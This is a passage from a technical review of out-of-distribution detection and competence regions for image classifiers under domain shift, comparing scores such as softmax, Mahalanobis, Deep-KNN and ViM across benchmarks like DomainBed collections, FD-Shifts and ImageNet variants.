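They also used the scores as filters, with thresholds set on held-out images without artefacts. Filtering by softmax raised accuracy but hardly changed the proportion of images with artefacts. Filtering by the Mahalanobis score removed many of those images, yet accuracy on the remaining ones was sometimes lower than with no filter. This happened for images with and without artefacts. They set the ultrasound threshold using only about 55 held-out images, so the exact changes are uncertain, but they are consistent with the AUROC values.

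A simple example shows how distance can rank two inputs in the wrong order. Suppose a network has two features and separates dogs from cats using only the first, with a logit of h_1 for dog and −h_1 for cat. The dogs' features centre on (3, 0.5) and the cats' on (−3, 0.5). In both classes, the features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5. The table compares two pictures of dogs. One has an unusual drawing style that changes only the second feature, and the other has an ordinary style but looks rather like a cat.

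| Picture | Features | Network's label | Mahalanobis score | Top softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in an unusual style | (3, 6) | dog, correct | 121 | 0.998 |
| Dog that looks like a cat | (−0.2, 0.5) | cat, wrong | 3.5 | 0.60 |

The second feature doesn't affect the label, but it varies so little in training that the Mahalanobis score weights any change in it heavily. As described earlier, a real network has many directions along which features can change without affecting any logit. If a new domain shifts images mostly along these directions, nearly all of its images are unfamiliar, but the classifier labels them as accurately as before.

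*Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides a second case, from self-driving research. It studies semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Some training methods aim to make the network accurate in new weather or new cities, while others aim to make it uncertain about unknown objects, such as an animal on the road. Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of method on 200 images of bad weather and night scenes to which a generative model had added unknown objects.

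| Training method | Main aim | Average precision on unknown objects | Mean accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 3.9% | 78.6% |
| Rule-based image changes | generalise | 2.1% | 81.8% |
| RobustNet | generalise | 4.4% | 82.4% |
| PEBAL | detect | 20.7% | 81.3% |
| RPL | detect | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Gao and colleagues' method | both | 82.4% | 85.1% |

RPL found unknown objects far better than standard training did, but its uncertainty maps also marked known objects whose appearance had changed, such as cars in different colours and pedestrians in different clothes. Its accuracy on known classes was about the same as with standard training, so the extra uncertainty did not come with worse labels overall. One would expect this failure if unfamiliar inputs are not reliably misclassified. However, the evidence that known objects received too much uncertainty is mostly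 visual, and the accuracy figures cover whole images rather than just the parts RPL marked.

RPL and PEBAL change the network during training, unlike post-hoc scores such as the softmax and ViM, so their problems don't necessarily apply to those scores. Li and colleagues found a related problem when they trained a network to be uncertain about a set of outlier images. The network became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10%. They point out that engineers deliberately design networks so that their predictions don't change with position, noise or style. When this works, the predictions are less useful for detecting a change in style.

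The last row of the table shows that the conflict isn't inevitable. Gao and colleagues generated training images that contained both unknown objects and changes of style. They then trained the uncertainty function to rank unknown objects above known ones while giving a known object similar scores in its original and altered styles. Before they changed the network, learning a new uncertainty function on its frozen features had already roughly doubled performance on two validation sets. The features evidently contained useful information that the standard energy score didn't capture, though extracting it required artificial examples of the shift.

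### When a correct label should still be declined

Not everyone agrees that a system should keep every unfamiliar input it labels correctly. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some covariate shifts make the classification task ill-posed even though the classes stay the same, and that a detector should reject the resulting inputs. One example would be a scan too blurred to show a tumour. A score that predicts errors would also reject most such scans, because the network could only guess. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to describe the goal.

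Anthony and Kamnitsas digitally removed the artefacts from their 478 images and found that some diagnoses were correct only when the artefact was present. An artefact can raise the network's confidence, for instance by resembling an intensity pattern that went with a certain diagnosis in the training data. After filtering by softmax, these diagnoses made up a larger share of the accepted images with artefacts. They count as successes in the error AUROC, but they could become errors at a hospital where the artefacts go with different diagnoses. Familiarity therefore matters for a reason that accuracy on one test domain can't capture.

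### Can any added score mark the limits?

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) object in principle to all scores of this kind. They argue that declining to answer means claiming that the training data don't determine the answer. What the data determine depends on which hypotheses are allowed. For example, measurements in one region determine nothing elsewhere if a quantity may follow any curve, but they may determine a lot if it must repeat at a known interval. Fitting a network imposes no such rule, and in their view a distance or confidence score computed afterwards can't supply one.

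Their main experiment uses the function sin(x² + y²). They trained networks on 1,200 points whose distance from the origin lay between 1 and 2.2, and asked for values at distances from 2.2 to 4. The function depends only on u = x² + y², which runs from 1 to 4.84 in training and from 4.84 to 16 in the queries. Since the sine repeats every 2π, or about 6.28, a query has the same value as some point in the training range if

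7.28 ≤ u ≤ 11.12 or 13.57 ≤ u ≤ 16

These intervals cover 56.2% of the query range, and the measured share was 56.3%. Anyone who knows the formula can answer these queries from the training data. A program that searched over formulas found the right one and answered the queries almost exactly, but its designers had included the sine among its building blocks.

Queries are answerable at distances of 2.70 to 3.34 and 3.68 to 4 from the origin, but not in the band closest to the training data, from 2.2 to 2.70. The average nearest-neighbour distance is therefore larger for answerable queries (1.16) than for the others (0.82). As a detector of unanswerable queries, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.69 in the wrong direction. Disagreement among six networks had an AUROC of 0.67, also in the wrong direction.

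This is good evidence that distance doesn't measure whether a question is answerable. It is weaker evidence against competence regions, which concern whether a particular network's answer is right. The networks' average error was 4.43 on the answerable queries and 4.21 on the others, although the function's values stay between −1 and 1. The networks were badly wrong on both, so a distance score that rejected every query would have judged these networks correctly. The experiment also used two input variables and an unbounded numerical output. Rocha and colleagues note that a softmax can't diverge in this way, and that networks with high-dimensional inputs often drift towards a constant prediction far from their data.

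Another of their experiments bears more directly on a network's own errors. Networks were trained to predict 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, and one group received r but not the direction. Their error was 0.046 at unseen angles, about the same as the 0.049 on familiar data, but 4.88 at unseen distances. A score based on raw coordinates could count both kinds of input as unfamiliar, although the networks were competent at unseen angles. An engineer could predict this difference from the design of the networks. Agreement between networks could not replace that knowledge of the design. A group of ordinary networks had an error of 2.42 at unseen distances, but their disagreement was only 9% of that, because they all extrapolated in much the same way.

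The objection does show that a score can't prove the classifier is right. Images from two new domains could produce the same features in the network, even though the classifier labels them correctly in one domain and incorrectly in the other. Any score computed from those features would be the same in both, so ruling out the domain where the classifier fails requires an assumption about the domains themselves.

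### A score only has to order errors well on average

A competence region doesn't need proof about each input, however, and it doesn't need familiarity to be equivalent to competence. It needs the classifier to be right more often inside the region than outside. If w is the share of familiar inputs, a_F the accuracy on them and a_U the accuracy on the rest, then accepting only the familiar inputs changes accuracy by

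a_F − [w · a_F + (1 − w) · a_U] = (1 − w) · (a_F − a_U)

Rejecting unfamiliar inputs raises accuracy on the remaining inputs whenever a_F exceeds a_U, even if both premises have many exceptions. With w = 60%, a_F = 85% and a_U = 55%, accuracy rises from 73% to 85%. For every 100 inputs, the system avoids 18 errors and gives up 22 correct labels. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is, but the score is plainly informative even though the classifier would have labeled most of the rejected inputs correctly.

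The same formula explains how filtering can lower accuracy. On the medical images where the Mahalanobis filter did so, a_F was below a_U, meaning the network was more accurate on the images the filter removed than on those it kept.

Combining scores can increase a_F, because distance and confidence can fail on different inputs. Anthony and Kamnitsas filtered first by the Mahalanobis score and then by softmax. The remaining diagnoses were more accurate and less often influenced by artefacts, but the filters refused more inputs. Li and colleagues added the two scores together and found an improvement on images of textures but no clear advantage on their other two collections. Neither score helps when a new class shares its features with a known one. However, Li and colleagues tested new classes, while the medical filters dealt with known ones.

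In Müller and colleagues' experiments on known classes in a new style, a_F was usually the larger of the two. Accuracy inside the region generally exceeded accuracy on the whole unseen domain, but ViM and Deep-KNN rejected many correct labels along with the wrong ones.

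## The main test: nine scores on 32 unseen domains

Müller and colleagues tested nine scores by leaving out one domain of an image collection at a time. They trained a network on the remaining domains, set a threshold using images from those domains, and ran the network on the domain they had left out. They did this for every combination of 32 domains, nine ways of training a classifier and nine scores, for a total of 2,592 experiments.

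### Six image collections

The 32 domains come from six collections. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gathered five of these collections in DomainBed, a software package for comparing training methods on the same data. The sixth is SVIRO.

| Collection | Domains | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 4 | animals, guitars, houses and people in photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches |
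| OfficeHome | 4 | everyday objects in art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photos |
| VLCS | 4 | photos from four older collections: Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and VOC2007 |
| TerraIncognita | 4 | wild animals, photographed by camera traps at four locations |
| DomainNet | 6 | objects in clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photos and sketches |
| SVIRO | 10 | computer-generated views of the rear seats in ten car models |

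The collections differ greatly in size. DomainNet has 586,575 images in 345 classes, while VLCS has 10,729 in five. PACS has slightly fewer images than VLCS.

The datasets also differ in what changes from one domain to the next. In PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, it is mostly the picture style. The VLCS domains all contain ordinary photos, but different people collected them for different purposes. In TerraIncognita, the camera moves to another place, which changes the background and lighting.

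Some of these tasks are closer to real use than others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to collect a small labelled set of them. A camera trap at a new site is a more plausible case, and *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations* (2023) describes TerraIncognita as a realistic test for that reason.

Leaving out a domain doesn't guarantee that the network has never been trained on anything like it. Müller and colleagues used DomainBed's standard settings, which start each network from the weights of a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs. When photos are the left-out domain in PACS, the network has already been trained on about a million photos. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warn that the usual procedure may leak information about the test domain.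 The problem is larger for newer models trained on images from across the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* notes that web-scale training data cover so many styles that they may include the test domains. The results below may not apply to these models, since they have probably been trained on cartoons and sketches.

### 288 networks and one threshold rule

Three of the nine classifiers, a ResNet and two kinds of transformer, come from ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimises the average error over all training images regardless of their domain. The other six come from training methods designed to make networks robust to domain shift. Each classifier was trained once for each of the 32 tasks, giving 288 networks. One lucky or unlucky run could distort an individual result, but it would hardly change a median.

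For each task, Müller and colleagues split the images from the training domains into three parts. They used the first to train the network and fit any score that needs fitting, the second to set the threshold α95, and the third to measure the network's accuracy on the training domains.

For each experiment, they report coverage on the new domain and two differences in accuracy:

- OOD-Gain is the accuracy inside the competence region on the new domain, minus the accuracy on the whole new domain. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution.)
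- ID-Gain is the accuracy inside the region on the new domain, minus the accuracy on the training domains. (ID stands for in-distribution.)

Suppose a network labels 90% of held-out training-domain images correctly, 70% of the cartoons, and 82% of the cartoons inside the region. Its OOD-Gain is then 12 percentage points and its ID-Gain is −8. The filter improves accuracy on the cartoons, but not to the level a user would expect from the training domains.

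### The medians

The table gives median results for four of the nine scores. Each cell lists OOD-Gain and ID-Gain in percentage points, followed by coverage.

| Collection | Deep-KNN | ViM | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 11 / 0 / 66% | 9 / 0 / 66% | 7 / −4 / 84% | 1 / −8 / 80% |
| OfficeHome | 8 / −13 / 82% | 5 / −14 / 87% | 8 / −12 / 84% | 1 / −17 / 91% |
| VLCS | 2 / −9 / 87% | 2 / −8 / 85% | 2 / −10 / 93% | 0 / −11 / 93% |
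| TerraIncognita | 32 / −8 / 37% | 28 / −13 / 41% | 4 / −38 / 85% | 5 / −33 / 62% |
| DomainNet | 4 / −6 / 85% | 2 / −8 / 90% | 3 / −8 / 94% | −1 / −11 / 92% |
| SVIRO | 4 / 0 / 28% | 4 / 0 / 19% | 4 / 0 / 60% | 2 / 0 / 20% |

Deep-KNN, ViM and softmax all have a positive median OOD-Gain on every collection, which supports the idea that a score can be used to find the inputs a classifier handles better. The largest gains are on the camera-trap images, where Deep-KNN raises accuracy by 32 points but accepts only 37% of the images. Softmax accepts 85% of them and raises accuracy by 4 points. On PACS, Deep-KNN accepts 66% of the images, and the classifier's accuracy on those images reaches its accuracy on the training domains.

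The results are more modest elsewhere. Deep-KNN and softmax perform almost identically on OfficeHome, and no score gains more than 2 points on VLCS. ID-Gain is negative for all four scores on four of the six collections, so an engineer who sets the threshold at α95 can't generally expect to recover the accuracy measured on the training domains.

The Mahalanobis score does poorly, although it uses the same layer of features as Deep-KNN. On DomainNet its median gain is negative, so the classifier is slightly less accurate on the images the score accepts than on the domain as a whole. The Gaussian mixture model and PCA do no better there, and on PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS none of these three scores has a median gain above 2 points. The remaining three scores (maximum logit, energy and ReAct) stay within 2 points of softmax on every collection.

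Müller and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the threshold for an ordinarily trained ResNet. This tests their requirement that accuracy inside the region should fall as the threshold rises. Deep-KNN, ViM and maximum logit met the requirement in almost all domains. The mixture model failed to meet it in some domains of VLCS, DomainNet and TerraIncognita, so it isn't an admissible score by their criterion.

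Each median comes with a wide range. For Deep-KNN on TerraIncognita, OOD-Gain runs from 12 to 51 points, ID-Gain from −36 to 4, and coverage from 13% to 52%. Müller and colleagues label these ranges as 90% confidence intervals in their main table, but in the appendix they describe them as running from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results across test domains and classifiers. These ranges show how much the result depends on the domain and the network, so more experiments would not shrink them the way they would narrow a confidence interval, which shows how precisely the median is known.

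### Domains where the region failed

Much of that spread comes from differences between domains, most clearly in VLCS. The next table uses the same format as before, with one row for each left-out domain.

| Left-out domain of VLCS | Deep-KNN | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 2 / +13 / 93% | 1 / +12 / 98% |
| LabelMe | 0 / −27 / 98% | 1 / −26 / 94% |
| SUN09 | 2 / −15 / 79% | 3 / −15 / 89% |
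| VOC2007 | 4 / −6 / 76% | 3 / −6 / 90% |

The median ID-Gain of −9 for Deep-KNN on VLCS is not representative of any of these domains. The classifier labels the accepted images from Caltech101 much more accurately than images from the training domains. On LabelMe, all nine scores accept more than 90% of the images, and for each score, accuracy on the accepted images is 26 or 27 points lower than on the training domains.

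Deep-KNN's 98% coverage on LabelMe is particularly troubling. The threshold was meant to accept 95% of familiar images, so by this measure the LabelMe photos look slightly more familiar than held-out photos from the training domains. A user watching the rejection rate would not notice the problem.

At such a high coverage, the order in which a score ranks the images hardly matters. Accuracy inside the region can never exceed the accuracy on the whole domain divided by the coverage, because even a perfect score can't accept more correct labels than there are:

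accuracy inside the region ≤ accuracy on the whole domain / coverage

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that an ordinarily trained network labelled 63% of LabelMe correctly. At 98% coverage, the best possible accuracy is then 63/98, or about 64%. A stricter threshold would raise this ceiling, but Müller and colleagues' plots for Deep-KNN, ViM, maximum logit and the mixture model show that no threshold brought accuracy on LabelMe up to that of the training domains. They call this extremely rare in their experiments, at least for the logit-based scores and the feature-based scores Deep-KNN and ViM.

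Part of the gap may have causes other than familiarity. Leaving out LabelMe keeps Caltech101, which is easy to classify, among the training domains, whereas leaving out Caltech101 keeps LabelMe, which may be hard even for a network trained on it. The accuracy that ID-Gain uses for comparison therefore changes from task to task, and a negative value can reflect harder pictures as well as a harmful shift. The people who assembled the four collections may also have labelled similar scenes differently, for example when a photo contains both a person and a car. That would not strictly be a covariate shift, and no score computed from the image could correct for it.

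DomainNet has an even larger failure. Its median ID-Gain lies between −6 and −12 for all nine scores, but on the quick drawings, which are line doodles, accuracy inside the region stays about 50 points below accuracy on the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ordinarily trained networks labelled only 13% of these drawings correctly, compared with 61% of DomainNet's photos.

Deep-KNN must have accepted at least 70% of the quick drawings with most of the classifiers, even though doodles might be expected to look unfamiliar. Quick drawings account for a sixth of the DomainNet results, and Deep-KNN's coverage fell below 70% in only about a twentieth of all those results. Only 13% of the labels were correct, so accuracy at 70% coverage can't exceed 19%, even if the score ranks the drawings perfectly. A useful region would have to reject nearly all the drawings, and α95 doesn't indicate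 this.

The medians also hide smaller failures. Deep-KNN matches or nearly matches training-domain accuracy on three of the PACS styles, but it falls 9 points short on the sketches, even though it rejects about four in ten of them. ViM's coverage on the same sketches ranges from 35% to 86% depending on the classifier. On OfficeHome's clip art, Deep-KNN and softmax remain 28 points below training-domain accuracy.

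### Why gains at α95 can mislead

Deep-KNN and ViM have much better medians than softmax on camera-trap images, but that doesn't necessarily make them better scores. The scores accept very different shares of those images, and a score can gain accuracy simply by accepting fewer. In the earlier example of ten images, changing only the threshold raises the same score's gain from 15 points at 80% coverage to 40 points at 30% coverage.

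Setting every threshold at α95 equalises coverage only on the training domains, where every score accepts 95% of the images. Coverage still differs on the new domain because it depends on how much the shift changes each score. Deep-KNN and ViM scores change a lot at a new camera location and reject most of the images, while softmax scores hardly change.

A rough calculation shows what the two thresholds mean. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ordinarily trained networks averaged 47% accuracy on the left-out locations of TerraIncognita. If a network with that accuracy had Müller and colleagues' median gains and coverages, 100 images would divide as follows. The numbers are only an illustration, since the medians don't all belong to the same network.

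| Of 100 camera-trap images | Deep-KNN | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, label correct | 29 | 43 |
| Accepted, label wrong | 8 | 42 |
| Rejected, label correct | 18 | 4 |
| Rejected, label wrong | 45 | 11 |

Deep-KNN lets through 8 errors instead of 42, but someone has to look at 63 images instead of 15, 18 of which the network had labelled correctly. Deep-KNN's threshold is the better choice if declining an image is less than about 0.7 times as bad as letting an error through; otherwise, softmax's is. The gains of 32 and 4 points don't show which threshold is better, or what would happen if the engineer made the softmax threshold stricter.

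Comparing scores at equal coverage is fairer. To do this, Müller and colleagues plotted accuracy against coverage for ViM, maximum logit and the mixture model on the eight domains of PACS and TerraIncognita, averaging over the classifiers. The mixture model was clearly worse than the other two. Maximum logit was slightly ahead of ViM on PACS, and neither was clearly ahead on TerraIncognita. Müller and colleagues conclude that ViM and maximum logit trade accuracy for coverage in a similar way.

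At α95 on TerraIncognita, ViM gains 28 points and maximum logit only 5, but ViM accepts 41% of the images and maximum logit 85%. Their curves are similar, so most of the difference in gain must come from where α95 falls on each curve. ViM is stricter at this threshold, but it isn't much better at telling correct labels from wrong ones.

The medians still show roughly what an engineer can expect when fixing the threshold in advance at α95, including the caution that comes with ViM and Deep-KNN. Müller also tried thresholds from the 90th to the 99th percentile in *Robustness and Domain Generalization*, the doctoral thesis that includes this study, and found that the relative performance of the scores stayed fairly stable. The study also tested a threshold learned from accuracy on the training domains.

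A cautious score can reject many correctly labeled images. On SVIRO, Deep-KNN and softmax both have a median gain of 4 points, but Deep-KNN accepts 28% of the images and softmax accepts 60%. Suppose a network labels 96% of the images from a new car correctly and both scores remove all the errors. Deep-KNN would reject 68 correctly labeled images per hundred to avoid 4 errors, while softmax would reject 36.

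A separate analysis confirms that the feature-based scores discard many correct labels. Müller and colleagues split images from the new domain into those the network labelled correctly and those it labelled wrongly, then measured how well each score separated each group from images from the training domains. An ideal score would have an AUROC of 1 for the wrongly labelled images and 0.5 or lower for the correctly labelled ones, since there is no reason to trust those less than training images.

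ViM and Deep-KNN were good at flagging wrongly labelled images, but they also gave high scores to many correctly labelled ones. The logit-based scores kept more of the correct labels but let through more errors. This pattern is consistent with ViM and Deep-KNN responding partly to the shift itself, as the Mahalanobis score did with rulers and annotations on medical images.

### Adding classes the network was never taught

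Scores that react to unfamiliar inputs should be more useful when some inputs belong to none of the classes the network can predict. To test this, Müller and colleagues added images of unknown classes to the 16 domains of PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, taking them from similar domains in other collections. These images made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the test images, and the thresholds stayed at α95.

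The network gets every image from an unknown class wrong, so its accuracy on the whole domain falls as the share of these images grows. This drop alone doesn't raise OOD-Gain. Suppose a network labels 75% of the known-class images correctly, and its region accepts 80% of the known-class images with an accuracy of 82%. The gain is 7 points. If unknown classes make up a fifth of all images, accuracy on the whole domain drops to 60%, and the gain depends on how many of the unknown images the region accepts.

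| Share of unknown images accepted | Accuracy inside the region | OOD-Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, the same as for known classes | 65.6% | 5.6 points |
| 40% | 72.9% | 12.9 points |
| none | 82% | 22 points |

A score's gain would shrink if the score didn't separate unknown classes from known ones, so a rising gain shows that the score rejects unknown images more often than known ones.

OOD-Gain rose with the share of unknown images, most for ViM and less for softmax and maximum logit. To check that the pattern held across classifiers, Müller and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted OOD-Gain from the score, the classifier and the share of unknown images, while allowing for differences between collections and test domains. ViM and Deep-KNN had higher gains overall. The only significant interaction was that ViM's gain grew the most as unknown images became more common. Deep-KNN showed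 the same trend, but its results varied too much for it to be statistically significant.

They also measured directly how well each score separated images of unknown classes from training images when unknown classes made up a quarter of the test images. ViM and Deep-KNN did this well on all four collections, while each of the other seven scores failed on at least one.

This is the study's strongest evidence for choosing a feature-based score, and it fits what researchers designed ViM and Deep-KNN to do. The evidence is limited, though, because the comparison again uses α95, where ViM and Deep-KNN usually accept fewer images of known classes too. A stricter threshold on maximum logit would also have rejected more of the unknown images. Those images came from other collections, so a score could have reflected differences in image quality or framing as well as the new class. The alarm clocks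 and ambulances added to PACS are also easy examples. Unknown classes are much harder to detect when they resemble known ones, as with Li and colleagues' network, which gave dogs almost the same features as cats.

### Training for robustness did not improve the region

Six of the nine classifiers came from methods designed to prepare a network for new domains. GroupDRO gives more weight to training domains on which the network makes more errors. VREx is meant to make the average error similar in every domain. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, and SagNet is meant to reduce its reliance on texture. The other two are Fish and SD.

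Müller and colleagues found that none of the six methods was consistently and significantly more accurate than a ResNet with ordinary training, either inside the competence region at α95 or when they accepted every image. In the regression on the unknown-class test, which also included the two transformers, the classifier had no significant effect on OOD-Gain. An improvement might have been expected because many of these methods aim for features that keep their meaning from one domain to the next. With such features, a familiar feature vector should be a more reliable sign of a correct label, which would make the competence region better.

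They used DomainBed's recommended settings for these methods without searching for better ones, and VREx failed to converge on DomainNet. More careful tuning might have helped a robust method, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found some evidence against this, at least for accuracy without a filter. They compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including GroupDRO and Mixup, on seven collections. They tried 20 random settings for each method on each task and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. No alternative beat ordinary training by more than one point in average accuracy. When they chose the settings using data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% and the best alternative 67.2%.

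A robust method could increase the share of a new domain that falls inside the region, as well as the accuracy there. Accepting 80% of the domain with the same accuracy that ordinary training reaches at 60% would be a clear advance, but comparing accuracies at α95 would not show it.

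## Other experiments under shift, and why they rank the scores differently

At α95, Deep-KNN and ViM had the largest gains in Müller and colleagues' tests, partly because they accepted fewer images. Other studies ranked some of the same scores differently. In one large benchmark, softmax did best across most kinds of shift. In a later study, scores based on past errors did better than softmax, which did better than Deep-KNN. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different scores, at different thresholds, on different classifiers.

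### Softmax as the score to beat

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to bring together four lines of research that all try to catch a classifier's errors. Their main complaint is that researchers in out-of-distribution detection often say they want to prevent wrong labels, but grade a score on how well it separates shifted inputs from familiar ones. They give the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. People may disagree about whether an ape of an unfamiliar breed is an outlier, but it is clear whether the classifier labelled it correctly. Jaeger and colleagues therefore grade scores on how well they detect the classifier's errors.

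They use AURC instead of the error AUROC because some methods also change the classifier. One of these runs the classifier 50 times with random units switched off, a technique called dropout, and averages the softmax outputs, which can change the label. ConfidNet, by contrast, adds an extra network to an already trained classifier to estimate the probability of the true class. ConfidNet had the better error AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout made the classifier more accurate, so the averaged softmax had the better AURC. On CIFAR-100, its AURC was 6.7%, against 7.3% for ConfidNet. (AURC is an average error rate, so all AURC values in this section are percentages unless stated otherwise.)

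The covariate shifts in FD-Shifts include image corruptions, wildlife photos from new camera traps, tissue scans from a new hospital, and new subtypes of known classes. The benchmark also has tests with new classes, from which Jaeger and colleagues remove the known-class images that the classifier gets wrong. These tests therefore measure only how well a score separates images of new classes from correctly classified images of known classes. The table gives AURC for a vision transformer.

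| Test | Softmax | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new camera traps | 7.1 | 8.8 | 17.0 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 6.3 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| BREEDS, new subtypes of known classes | 10.5 | 12.0 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 21.9 |
| House numbers, new digits | 14.7 | 14.6 | 12.4 |

Softmax, either plain or averaged over dropout runs, was best or close to best on all the unshifted and covariate-shift tests. The Mahalanobis score, which was designed to detect new classes, did better than softmax on most of the new-class tests.

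The size of some differences is uncertain because Jaeger and colleagues chose the transformer's training settings separately for each score. On iWildCam, the softmax and Mahalanobis results came from networks trained with different learning rates, so the networks' accuracy may differ. The settings were the same on CAMELYON, where the Mahalanobis score still had an AURC about 50% higher than softmax.

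CAMELYON also shows that choosing a system by its results on familiar data can mean choosing the much worse one for new data. On scans from the original hospitals, the transformer's dropout-averaged softmax had a lower AURC than plain softmax (0.005% against 0.009%). On scans from the new hospital, its AURC was 30.4%, nearly five times that of plain softmax. The learning rates differed here as well, so dropout may not be the cause.

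FD-Shifts did not test Deep-KNN or ViM, the two feature-based scores that Müller and colleagues favour, so its finding that softmax was hard to beat is not evidence against them. The only feature-based score it tested was Mahalanobis, which also did poorly in Müller and colleagues' experiments.

### Distances to past errors

Heng and Soh tested Deep-KNN along with their own error-aware scores, Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN. They used two image classifiers, CLIP and EVA. CLIP was trained on pictures paired with captions and classifies an image by comparing its features with those of each class name. EVA was trained on ImageNet's labels. The test images came from ImageNet and from variants of it, such as sketches, corrupted photos and objects in unusual settings. Heng and Soh also trained a language model to classify Amazon reviews.

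The table gives AURC, averaged over seven image sets for CLIP and four for EVA. The reviews are from the shifted test set. Values are comparable only within a column, because the classifiers and data differ across columns.

| Score | CLIP | EVA | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 8.43 | 5.43 | 13.9 |
| Maximum logit | 11.3 | 6.99 | 14.3 |
| Energy | 21.5 | 9.89 | 14.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 11.3 | 5.60 | 22.2 |
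| Deep-KNN | 9.83 | 5.56 | 21.3 |
| Margin | 5.67 | 4.11 | 14.1 |
| Δ-MDS | 6.50 | 4.18 | 14.4 |
| Δ-KNN | 5.89 | 4.31 | 14.2 |
| Δ-MDS plus margin | 5.12 | 3.86 | 13.9 |
| Δ-KNN plus margin | 5.01 | 4.00 | 13.8 |

On images, combining the margin with an error-aware distance gave better results than either alone, but most of the improvement over softmax came from the margin. With CLIP, the margin alone lowered AURC from 8.43 to 5.67 without any stored data, and adding Δ-KNN lowered it by a further 0.66. On reviews, the gains were small. The best combination, Δ-MDS plus softmax, reached 13.6, against 13.9 for softmax alone.

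Much of the improvement has little to do with domain shift, because softmax ordered CLIP's answers poorly even on ordinary ImageNet photos. On those photos, CLIP's AURC was 9.08 with softmax, 4.83 with the margin and 3.98 with Δ-KNN plus margin.

CLIP also suits the error-aware scores, which need examples of the classifier's mistakes. It misclassifies about a fifth of ImageNet's test photos, and because it was not trained on ImageNet's labels, it should make plenty of mistakes on the training photos too.

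The test sets make these results harder to apply to an unseen domain. Each variant was mixed with ordinary ImageNet photos, so a score could do well partly by ranking shifted images below unshifted ones. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 85% of the ordinary photos and 45% of the sketches in a test set with equal numbers of each. A score that recognises sketches perfectly but orders images at random within each group has an AURC of 21%, compared with 35% for a fully random order. On sketches alone, that score would do no better than random.

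This may have helped Deep-KNN with EVA. On ordinary ImageNet photos, its AURC was 4.00, worse than the 3.32 for softmax. On the mixture with sketches, it was 7.15, better than the 8.15 for softmax. Deep-KNN may predict errors on sketches better than softmax does, or it may only recognise them as sketches. We can't tell which from the results on the mixture.

### One pair of scores, two rankings

FD-Shifts, Heng and Soh's experiments and Müller and colleagues' study all include softmax, maximum logit and Mahalanobis, and none of them supports preferring Mahalanobis to softmax under covariate shift. The results conflict most clearly on Deep-KNN, which gained more accuracy than softmax at α95 on several collections but had a higher (worse) AURC in most of Heng and Soh's tests.

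Both results could be true of the same score, because gains at α95 compare scores at different coverages and AURC does not. Even at equal coverage, two measures can disagree. Suppose a classifier gets six of ten images right, and two scores put them in these orders, with 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one:

- Score A: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1
- Score B: 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0

| Measure | Score A | Score B | Better score |
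|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the first four images | 100% | 75% | A |
| Accuracy on the first seven images | 57% | 86% | B |
| AURC | 23% | 26% | A |
| Error AUROC | 0.67 | 0.79 | B |

Score B makes one early error, which raises its AURC sharply because one error among two accepted images is an error rate of 50%. Error AUROC only counts how many correct images come after each wrong one, so B's early error lowers it less than A's four errors ahead of two correct images. A user who can check six images in ten by hand should choose A, and one who can check only three should choose B.

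### Corrupted images and new classes together

The type of shift also affects the ranking. *TrustLoRA* mixes corrupted images of known classes with images of new classes, using about as many new-class images as misclassified known-class images. Its experiments compare several scores on a network fine-tuned with AugMix, which trains on altered copies of each image to make the network more robust to corruption. They also include a network fine-tuned with outlier exposure, which trains it to make low-confidence predictions on a set of images from outside its classes.

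The table gives AURC on CIFAR-10, averaged over 90 mixtures at each level of corruption.

| Network and score | Mild corruption | Stronger corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, softmax | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| AugMix, softmax | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| AugMix, maximum logit | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| AugMix, Deep-KNN | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| Outlier exposure, softmax | 4.4 | 10.1 |
| TrustLoRA, softmax | 2.9 | 5.7 |

On the AugMix network, softmax did better than Deep-KNN even though the test included new classes, whereas Deep-KNN had the larger gains in Müller and colleagues' open-world test. One likely reason is that corruption makes known classes look unfamiliar too, so distance becomes less useful for separating them from new ones. The use of different measures, AURC and gains at α95, may also contribute.

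The ranking of AugMix and outlier exposure also depends on the measure. Under mild corruption, outlier exposure had a higher AUROC for separating correctly classified inputs from all those that should be rejected (0.935 against 0.907), but AugMix had the lower, and so better, AURC. This is probably because AugMix made the network more accurate on corrupted images, and AURC, unlike AUROC, reflects accuracy.

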